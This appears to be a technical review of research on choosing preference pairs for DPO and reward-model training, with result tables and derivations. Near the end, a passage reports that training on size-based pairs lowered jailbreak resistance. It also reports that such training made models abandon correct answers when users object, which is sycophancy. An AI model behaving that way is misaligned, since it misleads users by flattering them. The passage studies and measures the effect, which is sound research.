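### Results for the two uses

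All the final models start from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that the Tülu 3 project had trained on good answers. Melikidze and colleagues measure downstream performance as the average score on GSM8K, IFEval, TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval 2, and test the reward models on RewardBench 2. The starting model scores 0.506 downstream and 0.290 on RewardBench 2, where 1 is perfect. The table shows the gains over those scores, along with the judge's average ratings of the selected responses.

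| Rule | Downstream gain with DPO | RewardBench 2 gain | Rating of chosen responses | Rating of rejected responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 | 4.52 | 3.56 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.036 | 0.287 | 4.75 | 3.81 |
| MaxMin | 0.111 | 0.318 | 4.93 | 1.61 |
| DeltaQwen | 0.137 | 0.100 | 4.55 | 2.92 |
| InfoMax | 0.016 | 0.297 | 3.67 | 3.16 |
| DTS | 0.023 | 0.224 | 4.86 | 4.58 |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.016 | 0.230 | 4.86 | 4.68 |
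| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.312 | 4.75 | 1.97 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 | 4.71 | 2.11 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat a difference of at least 0.008 downstream or 0.02 on RewardBench 2 as significant. By that standard, all four rules that produce wide gaps beat random pairs downstream, and all three dueling-bandit rules do worse than random. DRTS and DeltaUCB score about the same downstream.

AlpacaEval 2 strongly affects these averages. Across only the other three benchmarks, the average gain is 0.036 with random pairs, 0.077 with DeltaQwen and 0.083 with DRTS. DRTS still gains more than twice as much as random pairs, but DeltaQwen no longer beats it.

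As intended, DTS's chosen responses are among the best in the table, but its rejected responses are nearly as good. At the start of training, DPO updates the model just as strongly on a near-tie as on a pair with an obvious winner, so training on near-ties makes many good responses less likely because of trivial differences.

Double Thompson sampling did much better in the 2024 experiment by Dwaracherla and colleagues. There, the reward model had to pick the best of many responses from one model, so training on comparisons between good responses helped. RewardBench 2, by contrast, mostly tests whether a reward model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

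### Good for DPO, bad for a reward model

DeltaQwen shows the conflict between the two uses most clearly. Its pairs gave the largest downstream gain, but its reward model gained only 0.100, far less than one trained on random pairs. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of text that two Qwen models produce. The reward model probably also learned a shortcut. The larger model's response is always the chosen one, so a reward model can fit every label by telling the two models' styles apart, which does little to help it spot a factual error in another model's response. In DPO, the same shortcut moves the policy towards the style of a much stronger model, which can improve its responses.

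InfoMax had the opposite result. Its reward model scored 0.019 higher than the one trained on random pairs, just below the threshold, but its policy did clearly worse. The ensemble predicts with little uncertainty that recent large models will do well, so InfoMax mostly selects responses from smaller, older models that sometimes succeed and often fail. A reward model can learn from these comparisons, but a DPO policy trained on them learns to imitate mediocre chosen responses.

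This helps explain why a similar uncertainty rule worked for Asghari and colleagues. They used their labels to train a separate reward model, and their candidates included no responses from weaker models that the rule could select more often.

### How firm the reward-model result is

DRTS and DeltaUCB appear to do well for both reward modeling and DPO, but the evidence is much stronger for DPO. On RewardBench 2, DeltaUCB leads random pairs by 0.061. Almost all of that lead comes from the focus domain (staying on topic), according to the domain scores Melikidze and colleagues published, where the gain is 0.553 with DeltaUCB and 0.209 with random pairs. The two are almost equal on average across the other five domains.

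The lead also shrinks when the experiment is repeated over five random seeds. DeltaUCB's gains averaged 0.101 downstream and 0.282 on RewardBench 2, and DRTS's averaged 0.114 and 0.277. The downstream gains are still more than twice the gain from random pairs, but the RewardBench 2 gains are about the same as the 0.278 that random pairs achieved in a single run.

Tuning may explain part of the drop. For each rule that uses the ensemble, Melikidze and colleagues searched a grid of 12 settings and kept those that scored best on the same benchmarks. Random selection has no such settings, so it could not benefit from a lucky choice. They also tuned separately for reward models and for DPO, so the datasets they released contain two sets of pairs for each of these rules. Random, MaxMin and DeltaQwen do not depend on the ensemble, so their results allow a more direct comparison of the two uses.

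### How many labels each use needs

A policy trained with DPO on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB outperformed policies trained on 60,000 pairs chosen at random, by the UltraFeedback rule, or by the dueling-bandit rules. The paper's claim that one-sixth of the labels can be enough is based on this result.

Reward models improved more slowly. They needed about 40,000 selected pairs, only a third fewer than the full dataset, to match a reward model trained on all of it without active selection. Random pairs also worked well for training reward models, which Melikidze and colleagues take as a sign that reward models need variety more than wide gaps in quality. A policy can improve quickly by learning a few broad habits of good responses, whereas a reward model has to recognise many kinds of mistake.

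### Other prompts

ActiveUltraFeedback repeated the comparison with the prompts from three other collections. In each cell below, the first number is the downstream gain and the second is the gain on RewardBench 2. "Original pairs" are the answer pairs that came with the prompts.

| Prompts | Original pairs | Random | DRTS | DeltaUCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork (80,000) | 0.044 / 0.377 | 0.033 / 0.223 | 0.101 / 0.256 | 0.095 / 0.262 |
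| Skywork and UltraFeedback (140,000) | 0.041 / 0.378 | 0.041 / 0.269 | 0.088 / 0.309 | 0.105 / 0.292 |
| Tülu 3 (272,000) | 0.043 / 0.297 | 0.052 / 0.360 | 0.107 / 0.348 | 0.114 / 0.383 |

The downstream advantage holds in all three cases, with gains at least twice those from random pairs. The reward-model advantage is less consistent. On the Tülu 3 prompts, DRTS scored slightly below random selection. On the Skywork prompts, both new rules scored more than 0.11 below the original pairs, which Skywork's developers had selected specifically for training reward models.

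### Other training algorithms

Melikidze and colleagues also replaced DPO with two related algorithms. IPO uses a squared loss that aims for a fixed margin between the two responses. SimPO drops the frozen starting model and scores a response by its average log-probability per token. The table gives downstream gains on the UltraFeedback prompts.

| Rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.123 | 0.166 |
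| UltraFeedback | 0.036 | 0.135 | 0.181 |
| DeltaQwen | 0.137 | 0.098 | 0.145 |
| InfoMax | 0.016 | −0.264 | 0.013 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.158 | 0.181 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.175 |

With random pairs, switching from DPO to SimPO raised the gain by 0.120, compared with 0.081 for switching from random pairs to DRTS under DPO. DRTS's lead over random pairs was only 0.035 with IPO and 0.015 with SimPO, and the SimPO lead is no larger than the standard deviation between seeds. DRTS and DeltaUCB reached their best scores with far fewer pairs under all three algorithms, and this is their main advantage with IPO and SimPO.

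DeltaQwen fell from first place to below random selection, which suggests that its success depended on DPO. InfoMax with IPO reduced the policy's accuracy on GSM8K from 0.758 to almost zero.

### When the saving is worth the cost

Every model in the pool writes a response to every prompt, and the pipeline then discards 28 of the 30. Generating the responses for UltraFeedback took about 600 GPU-hours, and having the judge rate all of them took another 600. Comparing the rules required all those ratings, but in normal use the judge would rate only the two selected responses, which would take about 40 GPU-hours.

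On these figures, labelling 60,000 random pairs would take roughly 80 GPU-hours, because only two models need to respond to each prompt. Running DRTS on 10,000 prompts would take about 110 GPU-hours. With a judge model, DRTS therefore needs fewer labels but more computing time. With human labellers at a dollar per label, it would save $50,000 on labelling.

A smaller pool reduces the cost and keeps most of the gain if it still includes weak models. With DRTS and DPO, the full pool gave a gain of 0.112, and a pool of the five largest and five smallest models gave 0.090. The 15 smallest models gave 0.073, while the 15 largest gave only 0.017 because they rarely produced a response bad enough for a clear contrast. This may also be why DeltaUCB succeeded where the widest-gap rule failed in Oh and colleagues' experiment, in which both responses came from the same policy.

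The savings with human labels are a projection, because a model supplied every label in the study. That judge scored 0.744 overall on RewardBench 2 but only 0.369 on precise instruction following, where guessing gives about 0.25. It is also one of the 30 models in the pool, so it sometimes rated its own responses. In early tests, the team used a Skywork reward model as the labeller instead, and the fine-tuned policies were much worse, even though the Skywork model scores higher on RewardBench 2 (0.839).

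The pipeline also labels a pair for every prompt it receives, including prompts too vague to produce a useful comparison. Melikidze and colleagues list prompt selection as future work, along with support for human annotators and a way to choose the responding models before any of them generates an answer.

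## Does the gap between two answers matter more than the quality of the better one?

In ActiveUltraFeedback, a wide gap between the two responses helped DPO, but the chosen responses in those pairs were nearly all strong, so it is unclear whether a gap between two weak responses would also help. Two papers address this question, both starting from the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model before its preference training. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue that the difference between two responses can improve a policy even when both are weak. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that the quality of the chosen response matters most.

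### Learning from two weak models

Under the delta learning hypothesis, a policy can improve by training on pairs whose chosen response is no better than what the policy already produces, as long as it is better than the rejected response. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the policy to imitate the chosen response, should not help in this case and may do harm.

Geng and colleagues tested this by counting bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used an average of 5.9 per response. Training it to imitate responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. Reversing the labels lowered the average to 1.1, while using pairs with three headings in both responses left the original average almost unchanged. When the paired responses differed, DPO moved the model toward the preferred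 heading count and past the counts in both responses.

The idea had come partly from a pilot experiment. They removed every response in UltraFeedback that came from a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger, then trained the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on what remained. DPO on the remaining pairs raised its average score over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.5, while supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen responses lowered it to 56.1.

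The main experiment replaces Tülu 3's preference data. The original responses came from a pool of models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, and GPT-4o judged them at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but had one small model write all the chosen responses and a smaller one write all the rejected ones, with no judge. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks. The starting policy averages 57.2.

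| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Policy after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Tülu 3's original pairs | Many models | 63.0 |

The best small-model pairs matched the original data, although GPT-4o rated their chosen responses at 3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for those in the original data. The 0.4-point lead comes almost entirely from AlpacaEval 2. When GPT-4o relabelled the small-model pairs, it agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of them, and the policy trained on its labels averaged 62.9.

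Calling Qwen 2.5 3B "weak" needs qualification. It is about as good as the starting policy on average, but it does better on 7 of the 11 benchmarks and scores twice as high on competition mathematics (63.1 against 31.2). The policy's gain in mathematics may therefore be ordinary learning from a stronger model. IFEval gives cleaner evidence for the hypothesis, because the policy improved from 71.3 to 78.6 after training even though Qwen scores only 64.0.

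### Where the gains level off

Geng and colleagues also trained the policy on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Performance rose with the average gap between GPT-4o's ratings of the two responses, up to about 0.55 points on the five-point scale, then levelled off. Preferring the 72-billion model's responses to those of the 32-billion or 14-billion model made the policy worse than no training. Both responses became less likely during this training. They suggest that this does the most harm when both responses are much better than the policy's own.

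Improving the chosen responses also helped only up to a point. When each model that wrote chosen responses was used in its best pairing, gains grew until that model was about as strong as the starting policy, and stronger models added little. Supervised fine-tuning helped only with responses from models stronger than the policy, and it helped more as those models got stronger. Even so, DPO with chosen responses from the 3-billion-parameter model did better than supervised fine-tuning on responses from the 72-billion-parameter model. The policy had already been fine-tuned on strong responses, which may have left less to gain from further supervised fine-tuning.

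### How two bad teachers can help

A proof for logistic regression shows how this is possible. A student and two teachers each classify points with a list of weights, and there is an ideal list $\theta^*$. Let $\alpha$ be the cosine of the angle between a model's weights and $\theta^*$, so a higher $\alpha$ means higher accuracy. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's answers moves its weights, on average, along

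$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert},$$

where $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are the weights of the better and the worse teacher. The part of $v$ that points towards the ideal is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive however poor both teachers are. Teachers with accuracies of 70% and 60% have cosines of 0.59 and 0.31, so this part is 0.28, and it can improve a student that is already 80% accurate.

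The rest of $v$ consists of the teachers' errors. The student improves at first if

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\,\langle e_0, e_v\rangle ,$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the student's cosine, and $e_0$ and $e_v$ are the parts of the student's (unit-length) weights and of $v$ at right angles to the ideal. The right-hand side is large only if the teachers' errors line up with the student's own. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost at right angles, so this rarely happens. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs with these accuracies would improve the student. Training must also stop in time, before the teachers' errors build up.

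However, language models are not randomly drawn. They learn from much of the same text and may share mistakes, and shared mistakes would not cancel as fully.

### Use in Olmo 3 and SmolLM3

The team behind Olmo 3, a family of open models, tried to improve its older preference data by having better models write the responses, but saw no gain (*Olmo 3*, 2025). The team thinks the responses had all become so good that they differed too little in quality. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes Olmo 3's final dataset as 125,000 pairs that prefer Qwen3-32B to Qwen3-0.6B, another 125,000 that GPT-4.1 judged, and 10,000 from longer conversations. The two large parts improved different benchmarks, and combining them worked best.

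Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025), an open model with 3 billion parameters, uses a similar set-up, according to the slides in RLHF Book's *from research to practice*. Olmo 3 uses the size rule but doesn't test the claim about weak data, since Qwen3-32B is far stronger than the 7-billion-parameter policy that learned from it.

### A formula for the trained policy

Pan and colleagues start from the policy that would minimise the DPO loss exactly. If $\pi_c$ is the distribution of chosen responses to a prompt and $\pi_r$ that of rejected ones, this policy is

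$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y\mid x)}{\pi_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, the starting model produces each half the time, and $\beta$ is 1. The better response makes up 0.8 of the chosen responses and the worse one 0.2. If their shares of the rejected responses are 0.4 and 0.6, the ratios of chosen share to rejected share are 2 and 0.33, and the trained policy produces the better response with probability 0.86. If the rejected shares are 0.6 and 0.4, the ratios are 1.33 and 0.5, and the probability is 0.73.

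Pan and colleagues conclude from the formula that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve. They correctly point out that if the rejected responses come from the starting model and $\beta$ is 1, the trained policy reproduces the chosen distribution, which gives 0.8 in the example. But if the rejected responses are worse than what the policy would write itself, it can surpass the source of its chosen responses, as it does in the example by reaching 0.86. This is a simple case of the delta learning hypothesis. In the formula, halving a response's share of the rejected data also has the same effect as doubling its share of the chosen data.

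### When rejected quality can be ignored

The argument for giving less weight to the rejected side depends on where the two distributions overlap. If two sources of rejected responses differ only in responses that the source of chosen responses almost never produces, the ratios for those responses are tiny with either source. The table adds two nonsensical responses to the example, with the starting model producing all four equally often and $\beta$ still 1.

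| Response | Chosen share | Rejected share, source A | Policy with A | Rejected share, source B | Policy with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Fair | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Nonsense 1 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.399 | 0.00 |
| Nonsense 2 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.72 |

Swapping source A's shares for the two kinds of nonsense would leave the good response at 0.73, as Pan and colleagues argue. Source B almost never writes the second kind, so that kind's ratio is 10 and the policy learns to write it most of the time. A real starting model would rarely write nonsense, which limits the damage. Still, the quality of rejected responses matters unless they include the mistakes the policy should avoid.

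### Two assumptions behind the theory

The formula assumes that the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently, which isn't true when a judge compares them. Suppose one model writes good and bad responses equally often, and a perfect judge labels pairs of them. If pairs of equal quality are labeled arbitrarily, 75% of chosen responses and 25% of rejected ones are good. For a starting model that writes good and bad responses equally often and a $\beta$ of 1, the formula gives a policy that writes good responses 90% of the time. But the good response wins every mixed pair, so the loss keeps falling until the policy writes only good responses. The independence assumption fits Geng and colleagues' data, where two models write separately and no one compares the results, better than it fits the sorted responses in Pan and colleagues' own experiments.

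Pan and colleagues also state a theorem that DPO never changes the probability of a response that is absent from the data. They conclude that a policy can write excellent responses only if the dataset contains them. The proof adjusts the score of each response separately, but a real network uses the same weights for all responses, so training on one changes the probabilities of others. Probabilities also add up to 1, so some must fall when others rise. The headings experiment is a clear counterexample, since no response in the training pairs had more than three headings.

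### Changing one side at a time

The experiments support the importance of the chosen response's quality better than the theory does. Pan and colleagues used a Skywork reward model to rank five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts. They then fixed one response in the pair at the top or bottom of the ranking and varied the other. The last column averages their scores on GSM8K, IFEval, TruthfulQA and MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

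| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | Other four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | | 12.7 | 65.0 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 71.2 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 69.9 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 69.9 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 69.1 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 70.4 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 68.6 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 68.3 |

On AlpacaEval 2, improving the chosen response from low to best quality added 10.7 points, while worsening the rejected response from high to worst added only 2.9. On the other four benchmarks, these changes added 2.9 points and a little over 2, respectively, so the larger effect of chosen quality appears mostly on AlpacaEval 2. On each of those four, pairing a high-quality chosen response with the worst rejected one even beat pairing the best chosen response with a high-quality rejected one, so the wider gap made up for the poorer chosen response.

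Another experiment separates quality from the gap more carefully. With the gap at about 3.5 points on the reward model's scale, raising the average score of the chosen responses from −5.2 to −3.0 increased the AlpacaEval 2 result from 24.3 to 33.0. Widening the gap from 1.9 to 3.5 with the same chosen responses increased the result only from 31.6 to 33.0. But raising chosen quality at a fixed gap also raises rejected quality, so the larger gain came from better pairs, not from better chosen responses alone.

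*AIR* (He et al.) found the same thing with the same starting policy, keeping prompts and annotation fixed. It compared pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 on a scale of 0 to 9 with pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less. Both groups had the same mix of score gaps. Training on the high-scoring pairs gave results that were 9.35 points higher on average, and 17.1 points higher on Arena-Hard.

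He et al. also found that moderate gaps of 2 or 3 points worked best. They beat gaps of 1 point by 1.29 on average and gaps of 4 or more by 5.42. When the team applied their rules to one dataset, one after another, the rule favoring moderate gaps added 0.45 points and the rule favoring high scores added 1.36.

The poor result for wide gaps is hard to reconcile with ActiveUltraFeedback, in which DRTS's pairs had an average gap of 2.8 on a five-point scale and worked very well. One possible cause is that selecting pairs by gap also selects prompts. A prompt with a gap of 4 or more between two answers has widely spread scores, and He et al. found that such prompts make poorer training data.

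### Mixing in on-policy responses

An excellent chosen response can still be unlike anything the policy would write. Pan and colleagues tested this by replacing part of an off-policy dataset. For 10% or 20% of the prompts, the starting policy wrote eight responses and the reward model picked the best. If this response outscored the existing chosen response, it became the chosen one and the old chosen response became the rejected one. Otherwise, it replaced the rejected response.

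When the chosen responses were strong, replacing 10% of the data with on-policy data raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4 and GSM8K from 80.8 to 82.2, but lowered TruthfulQA from 58.6 to 56.7. Replacing 20% did no better. When the chosen responses were weaker, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 25.8 to 27.7. The true gain may be only about 1 point, because the starting score of 25.8 matches what Pan and colleagues report elsewhere for a dataset with even worse chosen responses. They conclude that on-policy data adds to good off-policy data but can't make up for bad data.

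In *AIR*, pairs with one on-policy and one off-policy response beat purely off-policy pairs by 1.38 points and purely on-policy pairs by 2.56, averaged over three benchmarks. It mattered a great deal that the chosen response could come from either source.

| Pairs | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting policy, before DPO | 16.9 |
| One response from each source, either can be chosen | 29.4 |
| Chosen always on-policy, rejected always off-policy | 23.4 |
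| Chosen always off-policy, rejected always on-policy | 15.9 |

He and colleagues suggest that the policy learns to tell the two sources apart instead of learning what makes a response better. In the last arrangement, training also keeps making the policy's own responses less likely.

Yet Pan and colleagues used that same arrangement successfully, keeping the best off-policy responses as the chosen ones and having the current policy write new rejected responses throughout training. In their theory, this is close to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses when $\beta$ is small. Training pushes each response down about as often as the policy writes it, and these pushes cancel out on average. Their results are consistent with this, since DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and supervised fine-tuning scored 35.8. The rejected responses in *AIR* were written once, by the starting policy, so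 the pushes would stop cancelling as soon as the policy changed. That could explain why the two papers' results differ, although neither paper tests it.

### What else the gap contains

Always using the same two models has a similar weakness. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show that if the chosen model uses some feature of style in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the rejected model in a share $p_r$, that feature alone predicts the label with accuracy

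$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r\rvert .$$

If one model uses bullet points 70% of the time and the other 20%, looking for bullet points gives the right label 75% of the time, and collecting more pairs doesn't change this. DeltaQwen's pairs, which trained a poor reward model in ActiveUltraFeedback, have the same flaw.

Curci and colleagues took a dataset made with many models and a judge, and had single pairs of models rewrite its responses. The original data raised a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 policy's average score over four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while the single-pair data lowered it by 0.14. Drawing the responses from nine models, still without a judge, beat the single pairs for three of four other policies but remained well below the original data. These results contradict those of Geng and colleagues, who paired responses from Qwen 2.5 3B, treated as preferred, with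 responses from the 1.5B model. Their single pair slightly outperformed the original preference data on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 policy (55.0 against 54.8). Curci and colleagues did not test that pair, and most of their policies were smaller.

The gap between two models can also include unwanted traits. In the Tülu 3 experiment, Qwen 2.5 3B, whose responses were preferred, was easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model whose responses were rejected. After training on these pairs, the policy's average score for resisting jailbreaks fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on Tülu 3's own data also lowered the score, to 79.1, so the prompts probably contributed.

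Blank and colleagues measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. DPO raised this rate from 12% to 32% in Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model. Training on the size-rule pairs alone raised it to 35%, and reversing their labels lowered it to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of models, the log ratio of the chosen model's rate to the rejected model's rate explained 76% of the variation among the trained policies. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses raised the rate by less than half as much as DPO did. The policy had learned the difference between the two models, as the ratio formula predicts, even though the dataset contained no explicit examples of the behaviour.

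### How far saturation reconciles the two studies

The quality of the chosen response may still matter in Geng and colleagues' results. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model is 11.4 points weaker than the starting policy, and its responses produced the smallest gain of their three datasets. If Pan and colleagues' low and medium responses are also worse than the policy's own, both studies' results imply that better chosen responses will help. Both also find that some gap is necessary and that widening it further eventually adds little.

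Saturation cannot explain all of these results, however. Supervised fine-tuning on Pan and colleagues' best responses nearly tripled the policy's AlpacaEval 2 score, so these responses were probably well above its level. Moving from high to best chosen responses still added 5.6 points there. If the high responses were already at the policy's level, Geng and colleagues' curve would predict almost no gain. Pan and colleagues do not report how their reward model scores the starting policy's own responses, so that level is unclear.

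The small-model pairs conflict with Pan and colleagues' conclusion more directly. Training on them gave a score of 36.1 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 32.8 for Tülu 3's original pairs, even though their chosen responses were worse. The two studies may measure different kinds of quality. Geng and colleagues change which model writes the chosen response, whereas Pan and colleagues use a reward model to sort responses from several models. If that reward model and AlpacaEval 2's judge give higher scores to the same style, sorting by reward will improve the benchmark score even when the responses are no more accurate or useful.

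## Skywork-Reward-V2: curating 40 million pairs

Public collections already contain tens of millions of labelled pairs, most of them written and labelled by language models. Developers can use these instead of paying for new labels, but many of the labels are wrong. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues at Skywork AI (2025) tested whether correcting such labels improves a reward model more than adding further pairs. They gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million.

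*Skywork-Reward-V2* used the 26 million pairs to train reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The best one averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks and led *RewardBench 2* with 84.1. The previous best open model, which has 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8 on the same seven benchmarks. ActiveUltraFeedback built its ensemble on a smaller model from the Skywork family. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 as *Human-AI Curation Synergy*.

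### Stage one: searching for pairs like known errors

Stage one covers just under a million pairs in eight rounds, starting from 80,000 pairs in an earlier Skywork dataset. Language models first describe each pair. They note the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, and what a good response needs, and they write a short guideline for judging it. Human annotators then check some of the pairs, and their labels form the gold set. Judge models label others, which form the silver set. Each round has three steps:

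1. A reward model trains on the silver set and is tested on the gold set.
2. The pipeline searches the unverified pairs for ones that resemble the gold pairs, and retrieves more of them where the reward model did badly.
3. Several judge models label the retrieved pairs. Their instructions include up to eight similar gold pairs with the human labels. Each judge answers several times, and the pipeline combines the answers within each judge and then across judges.

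If $p$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the human label on a gold pair, the number of similar pairs retrieved is

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5, \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5, \end{cases}$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose the reward model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one. Then $p$ is 0.88, $8 \times 0.12$ is just under 1, and the pipeline retrieves one pair. If the model instead scores the rejected response 1 point higher, $p$ is 0.27 and the pipeline retrieves eight. A correct prediction never leads to more than four. If the model ranked 80 of 100 gold pairs correctly by 2 points each and got the other 20 wrong, the pipeline would retrieve 80 pairs for the correct predictions and 160 for the errors.

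This rule relies on human labels, so it can find mistakes that all the members of an ensemble share, which ensemble disagreement misses. But people must label the gold pairs first. The search also compares only the prompts and their descriptions, not the responses, so a retrieved pair may be about the same topic without posing the same difficulty.

### Stage two: filtering by agreement

Stage two processes the remaining tens of millions of pairs without new human labels. It uses the best reward model from stage one and a "gold" reward model trained only on labels that people had checked. A pair keeps its original label if the label matches the output of the gold reward model and of either the best reward model or the judge models.

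Suppose the original label prefers response A. If the gold reward model gives A a 70% chance of winning, the best reward model gives it 40%, and the judges choose A, the pair stays in the dataset. If the gold reward model gives A only a 30% chance, the pair is removed, whatever the others predict. A predicted probability of only 51% is enough to count as agreement.

Fewer than 20 human annotators, including some of the paper's authors, produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. The total was roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, less than 0.5% of the final 26 million pairs. At the paper's estimate of $0.10 to $0.70 per label, they cost roughly $8,000 to $84,000.

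Liu and colleagues also describe how to build a similar dataset for $50,000, but their example exceeds that budget. They allocate $25,000 to 50,000 human labels and $25,000 to 500,000 judge labels, which leaves nothing for the several million stage-two pairs they also include, which cost a cent each.

### Curated and uncurated data

Liu and colleagues compared curated with uncurated data using an earlier version of the collection, which had 16 million pairs. The table shows the average benchmark scores of reward models trained on all the data collected up to each point in stage one. "Flipped" means that the training data also included rejected pairs with their labels reversed.

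| Data up to | Original labels | Human-guided curation | Human-guided, plus flipped | No human guidance | No human guidance, plus flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed set | 70.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 | 71.0 | 70.5 |
| Round 1 | 70.5 | 74.0 | 77.0 | 71.5 | 71.0 |
| Round 5 | 72.5 | 76.8 | 82.0 | 73.4 | 72.8 |
| Round 8 | 72.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 | 74.2 | 74.5 |

With the original labels, the score rose by about 2 points over the eight rounds. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs in stage two did not make the reward model better than the one trained on the seed set. The team also trained a reward model on each of the popular public preference datasets and on all of them combined. The best single dataset gave an average score of 69.4, and the combination gave 68.9.

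A reward model with 8 billion parameters outperformed the previous best open model at an early checkpoint in its training run, after training on about 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of the 16 million. This shows how quickly a model can learn from clean pairs, but a developer could not get the same result just by labelling 290,000 pairs, because the curation pipeline used all the human labels and several reward models.

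The base model also matters. Trained on the same 26 million pairs, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 85.8 and Qwen3-8B averaged 79.3. This 6.5-point difference is larger than most of the effects in the ablations, which remove or change one part of the method at a time.

### Annotators with guidance and tools

Another set of ablations covered only the first round. Filtering the new pairs with judge models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points. Human curation raised it by 2.3 points over the seed model, and showing the judges similar human-labelled examples added 0.9.

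The annotators who did the "human curation" had a lot of help. They could use search engines and leading language models, and they had to search when a choice depended on facts. To check code, they had a language model run it. For many objective questions, a model had marked each response correct or incorrect before the annotator saw it. The annotators still made the final decision and were not allowed to leave it to a model.

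A separate test measured how much this help mattered. The same annotators labelled three different subsets of pairs, with more assistance each time.

| What the annotators had | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| No new labels (seed model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| The same, plus the written descriptions and guidelines | 72.1 |
| The same, plus search engines, language models and the full protocol | 74.2 |

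People working without help improved the reward model by only 0.4 points, not much more than judge models working alone. Most of the gain came from letting people check their answers. The subsets were similar but not identical, and reward models trained on them before the test differed by up to 0.6 points. The gains from judge models alone and from people without help could therefore be due to chance, but the 2.1-point gain when people could check their answers is much larger than that difference.

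A comparison of labelling methods on the gold set supports this. Judge models alone agreed with the gold labels on 75% of objective pairs, and people without language models agreed on 81%. Judge models with human guidance reached 87%, and 93% when they also saw similar examples. However, the gold labels came from the same protocol, so methods that resemble it have an advantage.

Judge models can also use such tools. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave a judge model rubrics, reference answers and code checkers to consult as needed, and reported better results than with ordinary judge prompts.

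### Why reversing rejected labels helped

A wrong preference label is still useful, because reversing it gives a correct one. Reversing a group of labels makes the group more accurate if more than half of them are wrong. Liu and colleagues asked people to judge random samples from stage two. People agreed with 86% of the labels that the filter kept and with 92% of the labels it produced by reversing the originals.

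If those rates hold for the whole collection, about 16.5 million of the 40 million original labels, or 41%, contradicted human judgement. Correct labels would then outnumber wrong ones by only 59 to 41, which would help explain why adding uncurated pairs achieved so little. This is a rough estimate because the paper does not give the sample sizes.

Flipping depends on an accurate filter. When the team used two older Skywork reward models as the filter, people agreed with only about 60% of the flips. In the runs without human guidance, adding flipped pairs lowered the score in seven of nine measurements, which covered the seed set and each round. With human guidance, adding them raised the score every time, by 2 to 5.2 points.

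In the final version, adding flipped pairs from the 14 million rejected ones raised the average from 85.8 to 88.6. The gain was particularly large on the hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark, where the wrong response is longer or better formatted than the right one. Accuracy there rose from 86.5% to 93.5%. Many of the original labels may have rewarded length and formatting, and reversing them may have taught the reward model to rely less on both, but the paper does not test this explanation.

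### Evidence from one round

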